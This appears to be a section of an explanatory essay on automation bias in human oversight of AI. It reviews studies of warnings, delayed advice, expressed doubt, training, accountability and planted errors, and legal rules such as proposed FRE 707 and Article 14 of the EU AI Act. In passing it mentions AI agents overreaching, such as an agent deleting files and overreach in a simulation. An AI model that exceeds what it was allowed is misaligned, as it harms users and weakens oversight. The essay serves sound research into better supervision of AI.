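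The other experiments are more encouraging about learned bias. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased reduced this bias among the 198 people in the second experiment and gave some protection to the 243 in the third. But participants in the third experiment who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked alone. Whether the AI wrongly reported disease or wrongly ruled it out made no significant difference.

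The students' own estimates of the AI's error rate, given after they finished the task, make it harder to blame a belief that the AI was infallible. The true rate was 16.7%.

| What students read about the AI | Average estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 22.3% |
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 27.3% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 35.0% |

The students who read nothing made the most errors on the misleading pictures, yet their estimate was the most accurate, though slightly too pessimistic. They may have started with a higher opinion of the AI and changed it during the task. They may also have known roughly how often the AI was wrong without knowing which of its answers were wrong. Students who expressed more trust in medical AI made more errors on the misleading pictures (a correlation of 0.37), but they too answered after the task.

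These results do not show that the warnings helped people tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. People could do the task well without help, so ignoring the AI would have been a good strategy, and anything that lowered their trust would have reduced errors on the misleading pictures. The same warning could do harm where the AI is better than the person. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested already gave a good AI too little weight, and a reminder that it makes mistakes might have led them to give it even less.

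Vicente and Matute also describe experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after reading about its performance. The effect was much the same whether they read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time or right 80% of the time. If reading about an 80% success rate lowered people's trust, they had presumably expected a higher one. This is indirect evidence that they overestimated the AI at first, although the figure may just have reminded them to think about accuracy.

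Warnings often fail when people cannot recognise the errors. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong but did no better than if they had accepted all its answers. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations of how an AI reached its answer did not significantly affect the performance of people working with AI.

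### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Forensic laboratories can protect examiners from bias by controlling what they see and when. An examiner might record the details of a crime-scene fingerprint before looking at the suspect's, and never learn that the suspect has confessed. The confession may well be evidence of guilt, but it doesn't show whether two patterns of ridges match. If it influences the examiner, the jury will count it twice, once as a confession and again as part of the fingerprint match.

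An AI system's answer is usually relevant to the overseer's decision, so hiding it permanently would throw away information. Designers usually show it only after the person has given their own answer. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a machine's answer.

Withholding AI advice until people have made their own judgement seems to reduce the harm from bad advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice lowered their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but participants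 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. It was also more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who don't are more likely to overrely in the first place.

Delay can also make people stick to their own answers. Kennedy and colleagues' respondents all made an estimate before seeing any advice, and most gave the advice less than half the weight. In the earlier example of doctors overseeing a more accurate diagnostic tool, the tool is right in 18 of 26 disagreements. If committing to an answer first led doctors to keep it in half of these disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, they would be right in 85 cases out of 100, compared with 90 if they always accepted the tool's answer.

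Whether to delay the machine's answer depends on which is more accurate, the person or the machine, and on whether the person can tell when to change their mind. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers committed to an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer. No comparison group saw the answer first, so the experiment can't show whether the delay helped.

Judging first is often impractical for someone supervising an AI agent because it would mean doing the agent's work. Davidov could not have decided which files to delete without going through the folders himself. He could, however, have taken a minute to list the folders that the agent must not touch. But deciding in advance does not guarantee better oversight. In Yan's simulation, people who set standing rules blocked less overreach than those who judged each action.

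### Expressed doubt, training and accountability

An AI system could direct people's attention to its weakest answers by expressing doubt about them. *“I'm Not Sure, But...”* (Kim et al., 2024) tested this with 404 people answering medical questions. When an AI search engine began answers with phrases like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and were right more often. A more impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

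An AI's expressions of doubt help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more common in wrong answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the AI expresses doubt about six of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. Someone who checks just those 24 answers could find six errors, compared with two or three if they checked 24 at random. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it is still hard to measure how uncertain a language model is. Even reliable probabilities may not be enough, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw probabilities and used them badly.

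Training people in AI has a mixed record. Biswas and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy scores expected the AI to be right slightly more often. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The training did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

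Accountability changes people's incentives more than their beliefs. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The paper attributes omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to people not considering other information and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. Accountability therefore apparently reduced errors even where belief contributed to them.

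But accountability helps only if the overseer can do something about the errors. Someone who must answer for commands they can't read may approve them anyway, or refuse anything unfamiliar. Refusing every unfamiliar command would stop more of the dangerous ones, but the user would be no better at telling them from safe ones and would probably soon turn off the approval prompts.

### Practice with planted errors

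An employer can give overseers practice by planting errors among an AI system's real outputs and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Without this practice, an overseer of an AI agent gets little feedback, because unnoticed errors look like correct work. Blind proficiency tests do much the same for forensic examiners.

There is some evidence that seeing errors makes people more careful. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI's advice less if they saw it fail at the start, and they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten pictures in their own experiment to avoid this effect. They also warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, any benefit from a visible failure seemed short-lived. Participants fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done in the first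 round, but practice alone may explain the improvement.

Planted errors also change the overseer's incentives. In the earlier example of when inspection pays, an employer who planted enough errors to make people check every output would lose $7,500 per 1,000 outputs if 0.1% of them were wrong, but save $40,000 if 2% were. Planting errors to enforce checking therefore makes sense only when checking is already worthwhile.

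Planting errors also lets the employer measure how well oversight works. If an overseer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the employer can estimate that they catch roughly 60% of similar real ones. By also counting how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, the employer can tell whether practice has made them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones or just more suspicious. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Overseers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, as one of Dissanayake's participants did when he or she began to suspect a trap.

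### Rules for courts, police and AI providers

American judges have been considering a different remedy, which is to keep unreliable AI evidence from jurors. Federal courts already require expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, but a party might avoid that requirement by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. For example, an officer who ran a face recognition search could report the result without knowing how the software works. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same reliability standards to such output.

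The rule is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed public comments in May and decided not to recommend action for the time being. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version would take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging towards shelving the project.

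The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result, and the party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In its note, the committee suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have access to it. This approach could separate good evidence from bad without relying on jurors, provided that judges can assess the validation studies. It would also put the burden of showing reliability on the party offering the evidence, whereas the English presumption that computers work correctly leaves the other side to find a fault.

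When a judge admits machine evidence, the note suggests telling jurors that machine output "is subject to error" and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The trials give little reason to expect this to help much. Special instructions had no effect in the experiment with the training video, and the instructions that reduced convictions in the fingerprint experiment included an error rate. Telling jurors how often the system had been wrong in comparable tests would be more useful.

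Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias, and to disregard or override the system. Vicente and Matute criticise current legislation for not defining adequate supervision or the skills that overseers need. Their experiments suggest that a reminder can reduce overreliance somewhat, but a reminder alone would leave most of the problems that the trials found. People who know about automation bias still need enough time, skill and information to find an error.

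For remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement. If each person would wrongly confirm an innocent lookalike 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so only 4% of the time. But if the same lookalikes always fooled both people, both would be wrong 20% of the time. Hiding the software's answer and the other person's verdict from each person would make their judgements more independent, but a close resemblance could still mislead them both.

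The same problem affects American rules against arrests based on face recognition alone. The federal judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case ruled that an uncorroborated AI match is not enough for an arrest. But the officer investigating Robert Dillon did obtain corroboration from a witness, who picked Dillon from a lineup. Detroit went further in 2024 when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a match. The city agreed that officers would not make arrests based solely on face recognition, or on a lineup that followed directly from it.

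Detroit's additional restriction matters because a lineup after a face recognition search may add almost no information. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. The witness's choice then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If phone records show the suspect was near the crime when it happened, and only one innocent person in 100 would have been there, the ratio is 100. A rule that requires this kind of evidence protects innocent people even if the officer believes the software never makes a mistake.
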